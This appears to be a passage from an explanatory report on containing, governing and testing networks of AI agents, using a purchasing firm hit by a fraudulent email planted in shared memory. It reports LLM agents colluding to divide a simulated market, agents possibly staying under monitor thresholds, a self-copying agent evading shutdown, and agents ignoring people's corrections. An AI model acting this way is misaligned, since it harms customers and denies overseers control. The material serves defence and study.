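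For agents, the quantity could be payments per hour, messages per task or new sub-agents per minute. A firm might delay payments when the hourly total reaches three times its usual level and halt them at six times. The gap gives staff time to investigate before payments stop. An agent that can read the limits might rush its remaining actions or stay just below a limit, much as traders do. It is not yet known whether agents would behave this way, but keeping the exact limits out of their prompts takes little effort.

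The analogy between halting trading and pausing agents fails in several ways. A group of agents has no single number that reveals trouble, as prices that everyone can see do in a market. A false note can sit in an agent's memory for three weeks without changing any rate of activity. A pause gives human traders time to find new information, but a paused agent resumes with the same memory and instructions unless somebody changes them. Halting agents can leave work half-finished, such as an order placed but not paid for. Market regulators can halt trading on every US exchange at once, but no one has comparable power over agents with different owners.

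### What survives after containment

Yang and colleagues list copied memories, files, credentials, delegated authority and spawned agents as things that can remain after the source of a failure is gone. An investigator has to look for each in a different place.

Copied memories are often the hardest to find. Searching for a false account number finds exact copies, but not a summary such as "use the supplier's new details". Investigators can use provenance records to find such summaries if the copying happened where the software could record it. They also need the issuing service's list of credentials, because an agent's own report may be incomplete. The list of spawned agents should likewise come from the platform. Stopping the parent agent is not enough, because each agent it spawned may have inherited the false note and the parent's permissions.

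Telling agents that something is false may not work either. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and someone had to step in to end the search.

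Deleting the file early would have removed the apparent proof, but agents with persistent memories might have looked for the file. It is probably better to replace a false entry with a dated correction that ordinary software protects from editing, and to restart the agents with a clean context. Investigators can keep the original where agents can't read it.

### Checkpoints, rollback and compensation

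A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and rollback restores it. This can remove a false note and every copy of it without anyone having to find them. But the operator must choose a checkpoint from before the failure began, so late discovery means losing more work. If a false note entered memory three weeks ago, last night's checkpoint contains it too, and rolling back far enough to remove it would also remove all the valid work since then.

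The operator can instead repair only the items that came from the false note, which preserves the honest work but may miss a copy. A third method is to restore the old checkpoint and repeat the honest tasks. Language models may give different answers the second time, and a repeated task could send a second payment. The software therefore has to record completed outside actions and block repeats.

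| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Removes hidden copies | Loses later honest work |
| Selective repair | Keeps later honest work | Misses copies without provenance |
| Rollback and replay | Recovers much of the honest work | Changes past decisions or repeats outside actions |

Rollback can only undo changes inside the system. Restoring the buyer's memory to Monday's state doesn't return money it paid on Tuesday, and could erase its record of the payment. To offset effects outside the system, the operator needs to take a new action, called a compensating action, such as issuing a refund, cancelling an order or sending a customer a correction.

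Compensation often depends on other people. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges were able to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices because their rules bound both sides of each trade. A firm that has paid a fraudster can only ask its bank to recover the money, and the fraudster may have already moved it. If a secret has been revealed to a stranger, the firm cannot undo the disclosure. Actions without a workable compensation should therefore get the strictest checks beforehand, or a delay during which the firm can still cancel them.

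### Restoring the purchasing firm

Suppose the purchasing firm has joined its logs but has not yet adopted trust labels or a register of approved accounts. As in the earlier log, note 212 has led the buyer to pay $4,800 to the false account on 24 March. Two days later, at 10 a.m., the real supplier phones to say no payment has arrived.

At 10:02, an accounts clerk puts a hold on all payments to that supplier. One phone call is enough evidence for a hold this limited. The clerk asks the bank to recover the $4,800 and checks the supplier's account by calling the number on an old contract. Purchasing from other suppliers continues for now.

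At 10:15, an investigator follows the log from the payment back to note 212 and the email. The on-call engineer blocks the reader from writing to shared memory and quarantines the planner, whose working context still contains the note. The payment service then rejects every grant the planner has issued since 24 March. This stops order 139, a second order to the same supplier for $2,300, which the buyer had planned to pay at noon, but it also stops a few legitimate orders.

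The investigator traces forward from the email and finds note 212, a weekly summary that repeats the account number, and a sub-agent that the planner launched to arrange deliveries. The sub-agent has a copy of the summary. The engineer stops the sub-agent, saves both notes as evidence and removes them from the live memory. A protected entry now gives the correct account and the date a person confirmed it. The planner restarts with an empty context.

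A colleague who took no part in the repair checks the result. The colleague searches every store for the false number, then runs the planner on the stock figures from 24 March with payments switched off, which should produce an order with the correct account. These checks show only whether the damage has been repaired, so the colleague also sends a harmless copy of the fraudulent email through the reader. In the first attempt, the reader writes another note and the planner prepares another order with the false account, so the same attack could still succeed even though the cleanup worked.

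The firm therefore adds the register that only an employee can change, and the buyer's software takes every account number from it. In the next test, the email produces a note but can't change where the money goes. The manager approves a restart at 3 p.m., with a limit of $500 per payment and a person approving each one. After a week without problems, the firm returns to the usual limit, though it may not get the $4,800 back.

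OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows why the test email is worth the trouble. Agents had a new message board by the day after evaluations resumed, because they still shared a server.

### When stopping does harm

An attacker who can set off alarms can use a circuit breaker to shut down a competitor's purchasing. Wu and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack on availability in which harmless-looking instructions make agents exchange useless messages until they block one another's work. If the breaker stopped the whole system at every burst of such messages, it would help the attacker. Slowing only the affected agents does less damage, and automatic stops can expire after a short time unless a person extends them.

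Attackers may also try to prevent operators from stopping the agents. The stop controls should run outside the agents, use credentials that no agent can access, and have a separate connection from the agents' normal messages. With short-lived permissions, an operator can stop agents by refusing renewals, but an attacker can also stop every agent by blocking the renewal service. It makes sense for most firms to let any one of several people stop the system but require two to restart it.

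The harm from a false stop depends on who relies on the agents. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, in which agents detect network failures and move critical applications to working hardware. Stopping those agents during an outage could leave customers without service for longer. Before anyone adds a stop button to such a system, it needs a fallback, such as fixed rules that keep the most important connections running while engineers take over. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people even when the agents could make them, which gives engineers the practice they need to do the work when the agents are switched off.

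## Coordinating defences when agents have different owners

The purchasing firm could quarantine its planner and clean its shared memory because it owned both. When a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the firm starts trading with an agent it can't inspect, repair or switch off. How well the firm can protect itself then depends on the rules it shares with the supplier.

### Who can act in each of three settings

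Reid and colleagues classify systems by the minimum governance that any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under common rules, which they either negotiate or accept when they join a platform. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority, and their owners can rely only on their own precautions and on standards that others have chosen to adopt.

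International aviation resembles federated governance. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same framework.

| Who can ... | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose identity checks | The firm | The marketplace, on every member | Each owner, but only on agents that carry a credential it can verify |
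| Share alarms | The firm's own staff | The marketplace, which can require members to report | Owners who volunteer |
| Delay a transaction | The firm | The marketplace, for all trades on it | Each owner, for its own side |
| Stop an agent | The firm | Its owner, while the marketplace can suspend it from trading | Its owner, or nobody if the owner has lost control |
| Compensate a loss | The firm, out of its own money | The member at fault, through the dispute process | The culprit, if the victim can find it |

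The firm loses most of its powers between the first setting and the last, and in the last nobody else gains them. In the extreme case, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues consider this a risk in open environments because nobody there has the authority to shut such copies down. The original owner can reduce the risk beforehand by capping spending and the number of copies.

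A firm's system can come to include agents with different owners without the firm noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers no longer has a single governing organisation once one of those people starts using an agent. The purchasing firm's reader cannot tell whether a clerk or an agent wrote a supplier's email, so the firm should assume that some of its suppliers already use agents.

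### The purchasing firm joins a marketplace

Suppose the firm and forty suppliers join an online marketplace where their agents agree on prices and deliveries. This is close to existing practice. According to Reid and colleagues, the company Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

The members first have to agree on what words mean. A fixed message format can guarantee that every order has a delivery date, but the buyer may mean the day the goods arrive while the supplier means the day they leave the warehouse. Each agent would then act correctly by its own definition. The marketplace can reduce such misunderstandings by providing a shared vocabulary and having both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before the deal becomes binding.

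Some mistakes will still get through, and they are harder to undo across organisations. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one firm, a manager could cancel the order, but here the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

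A cooling-off period gives the buyer time to catch such a mistake. But it slows every purchase, and a buyer could abuse it by reserving stock from five suppliers and cancelling four of the orders. A small cancellation fee would discourage this while still letting a buyer cancel a costly mistake.

Delays can also steady the whole market. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the seller with the lowest price. That seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all leave for the next seller, and the cycle repeats. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the trade slows this cycle. An owner who delayed only their own agent would gain little, because they would lose bargains to the others and the cycle would continue.

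Suppose the firm's planner finds a cheaper supplier outside the marketplace through a card published by the supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to deal with strangers. The firm can restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile partner can do little harm, or it can give the agent more freedom but let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. They call the second approach polycentric governance, because several independent authorities share the work a central authority would otherwise do. The registries and reputation systems this approach needs are still immature, so the restricted agent is the better choice for the firm. The planner could collect quotes from strangers in a fixed format, and an employee could vet a new supplier before the firm pays it anything.

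Coordination is further along in payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and both the cardholder's and the merchant's banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. That helps them investigate a disputed payment, but it doesn't establish that the merchant's goods exist.

### Google DeepMind's four layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, arranges the many protections the marketplace could use in four layers. It starts from the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do, but on this hypothesis it may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth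 combines the results. Together they can produce a financial report that none could produce alone, so testing each agent separately would miss this ability.

The proposal doesn't depend on that hypothesis, since most of its mechanisms would also be useful in a marketplace of quite ordinary agents.

| Layer | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Market design | Insulation from the outside economy, rewards and fees, tamper-proof records, circuit breakers, verified identities, reputation, self-executing contracts, limited roles, removal of planted instructions from shared data, caps on sudden growth in ability |
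| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to attacks, reliable interruption, a sandbox for each agent, alignment of each agent, interpretable decisions, defences against malicious prompts |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, detection of emerging general abilities, practice attacks, tools for tracing failures |
| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on monopoly, international coordination, protection of the infrastructure against capture |

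Market design is the main layer of defence. The market operator admits an agent only after linking the agent's cryptographic identity to a legally identified owner, and the same applies to any agents that agent creates. An agent's registered role then determines which tools and data it can use. The operator can also divide the market into sections, so that an agent has to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach an agent in another section. Smart contracts release payment automatically once software has verified the work, for example by counting delivered boxes. Such checks can't judge the quality of a written report, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge for such cases and acknowledge that people will try to manipulate it.

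Baseline agent safety sets the conditions for entry. Agents would need to be certified for resistance to attack, and recertified as tests improve. Authorised overseers would need to be able to stop an agent and all the work it has delegated, and to restart it safely if the stop was a mistake.

In the monitoring layer, several independent bodies would have authority to investigate and intervene. They would keep the exact alarm thresholds secret and change them periodically, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just below it. They would also study which agents work together and look for stable groups whose combined abilities are growing quickly.

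Regulators have authority from outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a company, which the law can hold liable without first identifying the employee who caused the harm. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Licensed private auditors could compete to certify agents against public safety goals, though competing for customers may tempt them to be lenient.

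According to the paper, the layers are robust together if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". This assumption looks doubtful because so many of the mechanisms use the same register of identities. If an entry is false, an uncertified agent can pass for a certified one. Somebody else then gets its bad reputation, overseers investigate the wrong owner, and a victim doesn't know whom to sue.

If each of the four layers misses 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get through. If 1% of attacks also corrupt the register and so defeat all four layers, about 1.01% get through, about a hundred times as many. The operator should therefore protect the register more heavily than any single layer, and keep some defences that work without it, such as the buyer's own spending limit.

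Tomašev and colleagues present the framework as a research agenda and acknowledge that many of its measures are not yet fully developed. No one has tested the framework as a whole, so the evidence for it comes from experiments on single mechanisms.

### Sandbox economies and their permeability

Insulation, the first item in the market layer, comes from an earlier proposal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of connected digital markets in which agents trade with one another. The idea concerns how far problems can spread between these markets and the human economy, rather than how to isolate a single agent.

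They classify these economies in two ways. An economy may be intentional, with rules that somebody designed, or it may emerge as more people start to use agents. It may also be permeable, so that events inside affect the economy outside and the reverse, or impermeable. They expect that without deliberate action, a large and very permeable economy will emerge. In practice, agents would take part in the existing economy.

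Some permeability is necessary, because a fully sealed market couldn't deliver a chair to the purchasing firm. Designers have to decide how many openings to leave and what to check at each. One option is a separate currency for agents. Suppose the firm's agents trade in marketplace credits, and the firm exchanges up to $10,000 for credits each day. If a pricing error makes the agents trade wildly overnight, the firm can lose the credits it holds, but its bank account is safe until somebody exchanges more money. The drawbacks are that the firm has to hold credits it can't use elsewhere and regulators have to supervise the exchange.

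Permeability is hard to control because it depends on every member's choices. If thirty-nine suppliers keep their agents inside the marketplace but the fortieth lets its agent read the open web, planted instructions can enter through that agent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Each supplier benefits from its own outside connection, while all members share the risk.

### When a deposit or fine deters misconduct

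Insulation limits the damage that misconduct can do, while incentives aim to make it unprofitable. The basic condition is simple. If cheating brings a gain of $G$, the chance of a penalty is $p$ and the penalty costs $S$, then cheating doesn't pay on average when

$$pS \ge G$$

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to firms that collude, where $G$ is the extra profit from collusion in each round.

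Suppose a supplier's agent can make an extra $600 by inventing a shortage, as the dishonest supplier did earlier. The marketplace holds a deposit that the supplier loses if an investigation finds the claim false. Assume the supplier keeps the $600 either way.

| Deposit | Chance of detection | Average loss from the penalty | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | $200 | Gain of $400 |
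| $2,000 | 20% | $400 | Gain of $200 |
| $3,000 | 20% | $600 | Nothing |
| $2,000 | 40% | $800 | Loss of $200 |

Better detection can therefore replace a larger deposit, which is useful because large deposits also hurt honest suppliers. If investigators wrongly confiscate the $3,000 deposit after 1% of honest orders, each honest order costs the supplier $30 on average, which it will probably add to its prices.

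A deposit must also grow with the number of orders it covers. If the supplier cheats on ten orders at once, it gains $6,000. With a 20% chance of detection for each order, investigators have about an 89% chance of catching at least one, but the supplier can lose its $3,000 deposit only once. It therefore still gains about $3,300 on average. To remove that gain, the marketplace would have to hold at least about $6,700 or limit how many orders a supplier can have open.

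Reputation works as a penalty too, because a supplier with a bad name loses future business. If it expects twenty more orders with a profit of $100 each, its reputation is worth $2,000. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is $400, too little to deter a $600 fraud. The deterrent also weakens as the relationship nears its end. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are highest and then cheats. A deposit suits the final order better because it keeps its value, especially if it rises with the size of the order.

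Fees instead make agents pay for harm they cause others. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that fills up with near-duplicates, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent whose entry is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, while one that adds something new and verifiable would pay little. They also consider a tiny charge for each interaction to discourage floods of messages. Either fee could do harm by discouraging agents from independently confirming important facts, which helps the marketplace even though it adds redundant information.

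These calculations all assume that somebody responds to financial incentives. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, which may exist for only a few minutes. The owner pays the fine and can then change or withdraw the agent. For the penalty to work faster, the agent must know about it while deciding what to do.

### Enforced rules in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether such information, backed by real fines, stops agents from colluding. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two products. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits from the previous 30 rounds and kept notes on their plans.

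In an earlier experiment with this kind of market, Lin and colleagues found that firms run by GPT-4o learned to divide it, with each firm specialising in the product it could make more cheaply. Some simple arithmetic shows why. In that experiment, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, in opposite order. The price of each product was

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the total quantity. If the firms compete on both products, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and charges the most profitable price, the price is $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Dividing the market is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm, and customers pay for it.

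The new study compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, the researchers added a "public governance graph", a published file that lists the standings a firm can have, the events that move it from one standing to another, and the consequences.

Ordinary software enforced the file. One program checked the public quantities for four warning signs: firms changing output in step, output that hardly varied between firms, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. Another program gave offenders a warning, then a fine, and then suspended them from the market. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a firm a credit that reduced later fines. In every round, each agent read a notice with its current status, the penalties and the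 way to recover.

In the earlier experiment, a 35% fine on $1,800 comes to $630. By the condition for deterrence, dividing the market then becomes unprofitable when the chance of a fine in a round exceeds 56%. A 26% chance is enough with the 75% fine, and a 20% chance is enough with the 100% fine.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each condition, making 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated products than competing firms would.

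| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made hardly any difference overall. It lowered the average score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairs. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion.

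This is good evidence that a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for enforcement. It is weaker evidence that the enforced market was competitive, because the program that imposed the fines tracked concentration and specialisation, the same two things the collusion score measures. An agent could learn to spread its production just enough to avoid fines and improve its score without charging customers less. Lower profits don't show that the market was competitive either, because the fines themselves reduce profits.

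The threat alone was also not enough. The software acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The agents received nearly five fines per run, so they often broke the rules and changed course afterwards. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated notices, which may have worked partly as clearer instructions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a simple market with two firms is a narrow test, and that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. *Distributional AGI Safety* keeps its alarm thresholds secret, which conflicts with their public file. A marketplace could combine the two approaches by publishing what it forbids, the penalties and the right of appeal, while keeping secret the exact thresholds that trigger an investigation. Members could then understand the rules but would find it harder to stay just below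 the thresholds.

### False identities, false praise and collusion

Fines and deposits work only if an offender can't return under another name. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. Some people may have good reasons to run many agents, but a system that counts each agent as a separate party would be easy to manipulate.

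A dishonest supplier could register a hundred agents that praise one another. A refundable deposit of $3,000 per agent, or $300,000 in total, may not deter the supplier, because agents that only exchange praise may never commit an offence that investigators notice, and the supplier would then get the money back. A non-refundable registration fee would be a better deterrent. The most direct remedy is to tie every agent to a verified owner and count all of an owner's agents as one. However, verification relies on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which are hard to check for a very large population, and a criminal can recruit other people to register.

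Praise can also mislead even when every reviewer is real. Reid and colleagues cite work in which language models that combined reports about an agent gave too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. They conclude that a reputation system has to reward negative reports. Competitors could exploit this by making false complaints, so the marketplace should accept reports only about completed trades and ask for evidence. A supplier could still trade with itself through a friend's company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular payments, which would expose the simpler schemes.

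Collusion poses a different problem because the owners benefit from it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software (without language models). Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, even though the stations' programs had no explicit way to communicate. If the marketplace's suppliers earn more when their agents raise prices together, none of them has much reason to report it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require monitoring of every member, including the agents' written reasoning and price changes across the whole market. They also warn against training agents to avoid the monitor's alarms, because that would encourage the agents to coordinate in ways the monitor can't detect.

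The marketplace may not be a neutral judge, because if it charges a percentage of each sale, higher prices increase its income too. An outside auditor or a buyers' representative should therefore have access to the price data.

### Concentrated power and unequal access

An operator that controls the register, the deposits and the power to suspend agents can also abuse them, for example by favouring its own agents or excluding a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture. They acknowledge an unresolved tension, since enforcement needs some central authority and that authority is itself a target. It would help to divide the work, with one organisation running the register, another holding the deposits and a third hearing appeals. This would prevent a corrupt operator from both accusing a supplier and keeping the supplier's deposit, although disputes would take longer.

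Power can also become concentrated in a few members. *Virtual Agent Economies* and the study by Reid and colleagues both cite evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals. Their owners can spend the profits on still better agents, and a good reputation brings more business, which improves the reputation further. Tomašev and colleagues propose extra inspections and taxes when one owner or group accumulates excessive computing power. But firms also grow because they are good at their work. A tax would have to distinguish efficiency from dangerous control, and the proposal gives no formula for doing so.

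To address unequal access, *Virtual Agent Economies* draws on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of virtual currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and that people without agents have nobody to bid for them. The idea would not suit the whole purchasing market, where buyers spend their own money, but the marketplace could use it to allocate scarce resources it controls, such as priority during busy hours.

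Deposits can make inequality worse. At $3,000 per open order, a small workshop with twenty orders has to tie up $60,000. An insurer could guarantee the deposit for a premium, but a new supplier without a record would pay the highest premium. The marketplace could instead let newcomers start with small orders and small deposits, which would also limit how much a fraudster could steal under a new name.

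### Sharing alarms and stopping together

A criminal who sends a false account number to the purchasing firm has probably sent it to other buyers. If the first victim reports the number within an hour, the others can block it. But the victim gains little from reporting and may worry that customers will think the firm careless.

Reid and colleagues write that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that the press or the victims have already revealed. They say that firms find many subtler failures internally but don't share them, although these would be the most useful to others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues add that privacy rules and other laws can prevent organisations from pooling their full logs.

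A marketplace can deal with part of this by making reports a condition of membership and asking for very little information. A useful first report needs only the false account number, the time, the route and the action other members should take. The victim can keep the full logs, and each organisation can sign its own records so that investigators can join them later. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict access to shared incident data to approved human overseers and monitoring systems, to keep attackers from learning from it.

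Members also need a reason to report honestly. One possibility comes from competition law, where a firm that confesses early to joining a cartel may get a smaller penalty. The marketplace could reduce the fine for a member that promptly reports its own agent and increase it for one that hides a failure. It would still have to make the member compensate its victims, because otherwise a member could avoid paying for much of the harm by confessing.

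Without a shared response plan, Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after the July break-in was disclosed to connect their investigations. With a plan, each would have known in advance whom to call and which credentials to compare first.

Stopping a failure across several platforms is harder still. The marketplace can suspend an agent from its own market, but the agent may continue to trade elsewhere. Reid and colleagues find that most of the technical parts exist, including circuit breakers, procedures for withdrawing bad software, and the emergency teams that already coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. But there is no organisation that brings the operators together, and no legal protection for an operator that halts a service others depend on. An operator that acts on a false alarm may face claims from everyone whose business it interrupted.

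Until somebody fills that gap, pairs of organisations can make smaller agreements. The purchasing firm and its main suppliers could each name a person with the authority to pause trading between them, and agree that a pause ends after four hours unless both sides extend it. They could also agree in advance who pays for spoiled or late goods. A yearly practice run would show whether the phone numbers still work and whether pending orders stop.

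### Duties in official guidance

Some official guidance now addresses who should do what. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the study by Reid and colleagues as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The study separates the steps a firm can take against each risk from those that require a shared agreement or public infrastructure, but it makes no policy recommendations and imposes no duties. The department's summary of the study refers firms to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote, for guidance on the safety of single agents.

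The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* came out of a 2026 workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo concludes that current frameworks for governance and risk management are not equipped for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact. It proposes principles and practical steps, which have no legal force.

Reid and colleagues describe issuing identities to agents as a public task that seems especially suitable for government support. They compare it to Let's Encrypt, a free service that gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. Technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer, and no single company has the standing or the funding to become one. They suggest that a standards body could take on the task with public money.

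In the meantime, a firm can use contracts to get binding commitments from its partners. The purchasing firm's contract with a supplier could require each side to identify the owner behind every agent, keep signed records for a year, report an incident within an hour and honour a request to pause. It could also set the cooling-off period, name an arbitrator and specify who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Such a contract makes the supplier answerable for its agent. It doesn't bind a stranger who sends a fraudulent email, so the firm still needs its own register of accounts and limit on payments.

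## Testing whether the defences work together

The purchasing firm now has several defences, including a mail filter, labels on stored claims, a register of approved accounts, spending limits and a monitor. Testing each one separately may not show how much protection they give together. One defence can make up for another's weakness, duplicate its work or interfere with it. To find out which, a tester has to run the complete system, change one thing and run it again.

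### One agent, several agents and one connection fewer

A useful baseline is a single agent that reads the mail, decides what to order and pays. It has the same model, tools, information and computing budget as the three agents have together. The tester sends both versions the same fraudulent emails. If the single agent pays the attacker in 30% of runs and the three agents in 31%, the weakness probably has little to do with having several agents. If the three agents pay in 45% of runs, dividing the work has made the firm less safe, and if they pay in 15%, it has helped.

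The tester keeps all three agents and removes one connection at a time to see how the harm travels. Cutting the reader's direct messages to the planner closes route A, and hiding the reader's notes closes route B. If harm falls only when the notes are hidden, the attack is travelling through the shared memory. But a planner that has lost its information may stop ordering altogether, which also prevents fraud. The tester therefore needs to run honest orders through each version as well.

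For harms that need several agents, such as collusion, Yang and colleagues recommend that testers keep the group and change the relation under study. For example, researchers studied prompts that become harmful only when agents assemble them, and tested the fragments individually as well as combined. CalBench, a privacy benchmark, compares ways of coordinating agents while keeping the same limits on who may know what.

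Most published tests lack such comparisons. In their September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied a harm that a single agent could also cause, but only six compared the system with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on the system they tested, but not that the number of agents matters. The review also counted 36 works on harms that have no single-agent version (some works belong to both groups). Only 12 of these made a comparison that focused on the relation between the agents.

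### A two-by-two test

Suppose the tester wants to know how a local defence and a system-level one work together. The tester builds four versions of the system and counts the frauds that end in a payment. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | No system-level defence | System-level defence |
|---|---|---|
| No local defence | 40% | 25% |
| Local defence | 20% | To be measured |

On its own, the local defence cuts harm to a half of its original rate, and the system-level defence cuts it to five-eighths. If each has the same proportional effect when the other is present, the two together should give 40% × 1/2 × 5/8 = 12.5%. In general, the expected rate is

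$$h_{LS} = \frac{h_L \times h_S}{h_0}$$

where $h_0$ is the rate of harm with no defence, $h_L$ the rate with the local defence and $h_S$ the rate with the system-level one.

If the measured rate is 4%, the defences reinforce each other. Adding the system-level defence to the local one removes four-fifths of the remaining harm, whereas using it alone removes three-eighths of the original harm. This could happen if the local defence makes the reader label every outside claim and the system-level defence blocks payments that depend on labelled claims.

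If the measured rate is 18%, the system-level defence removes only a tenth of the harm that the local one leaves, so the two overlap. They may miss the same emails because they run on the same model. However, overlap doesn't prove that they share a flaw, because some emails may be hard for any defence to recognise. The tester can check this by measuring the overlap separately for easy and difficult emails.

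Adding the reductions would predict 5%, which is 40% minus 20 and 15 percentage points. A result of 8% would then count as overlap, although it counts as reinforcement under multiplication. Multiplication is usually the better standard here because a defence can only stop attacks that the other one has let through.

The test also needs more runs than people tend to expect. With 100 runs of each version, a result of 18% is 1.44 times the expected rate, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 0.7 to 2.9. The interval includes 1, which would mean no interaction, so the tester can't yet claim that the defences overlap. Excluding 1 takes about 400 runs of each version, or 1,600 in total. Using the same emails and stock figures in all four versions removes some of the chance variation and should reduce that number.

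### Removing defences one at a time

An ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Testing every combination of five defences requires 32 versions of the system, but an ablation study can use just seven: the full system, the undefended system and the five versions with one defence missing.

The shortcut can mislead when defences overlap. In the example where both together give 18% harm, removing the system-level defence raises harm to only 20%. Without the local defence, though, the same system-level defence prevents 15 harmful runs in every 100. An ablation done while the other defences are working will therefore undervalue a backup, and a manager might switch it off to save money.

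A reasonable compromise is to remove each defence on its own, then remove together any two that share a model, a memory store or an administrator. The defence contract lists what each defence has to trust, so testers can use it to choose the pairs. Five defences form only ten pairs, and few of those pairs will have much in common.

Several of the 2026 studies already described contain parts of such a test. Chenglin Yang's comparison of text patterns and language-model judges is the closest to a two-by-two test, because it measured what pairs of checks missed together as well as what each missed alone. The ablation in *SAIGuard* showed that its simulation adds little. Peters-Gill and colleagues joined their CaMeL defences at the handoffs, but the separate defences had already let so few attacks through that the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement. A harder set of attacks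 would better show what joining the defences adds. The experiment on collusion between simulated firms needed one more version, with the notices but no fines.

### Measuring more than harm

A system that refuses every order stops all fraud but does no useful work, so the tester needs separate figures for harm, useful work, delay, false stops and recovery. The figures below cover the first four for the example in which the defences reinforce each other, and are again illustrative.

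| | No defence | Local | System-level | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that end in a payment | 40% | 20% | 25% | 4% |
| Honest orders completed without help | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Honest orders wrongly stopped | 0% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Average delay per honest order | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 39 minutes |

If the two defences produced false stops independently, together they would stop about 5% of honest orders. They stop 11%, so they also interact in their false stops. Perhaps the local filter rewrites emails in a style that the system-level monitor flags. Most of the delay comes from stopped orders, which wait about five hours for a person.

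The value of the combination depends on how common fraud is. Suppose that each month the firm handles 1,000 honest orders and one attempted fraud of $4,800. Compared with the local defence alone, the combination prevents an average of about $770 a month in fraud losses. It also stops 90 more honest orders, which costs $1,800 in staff time at $20 an order. The firm would do better to fix the clash between the filter and the monitor before switching both on. With ten attempted frauds a month, the combination would save more than it costs, even with the clash.

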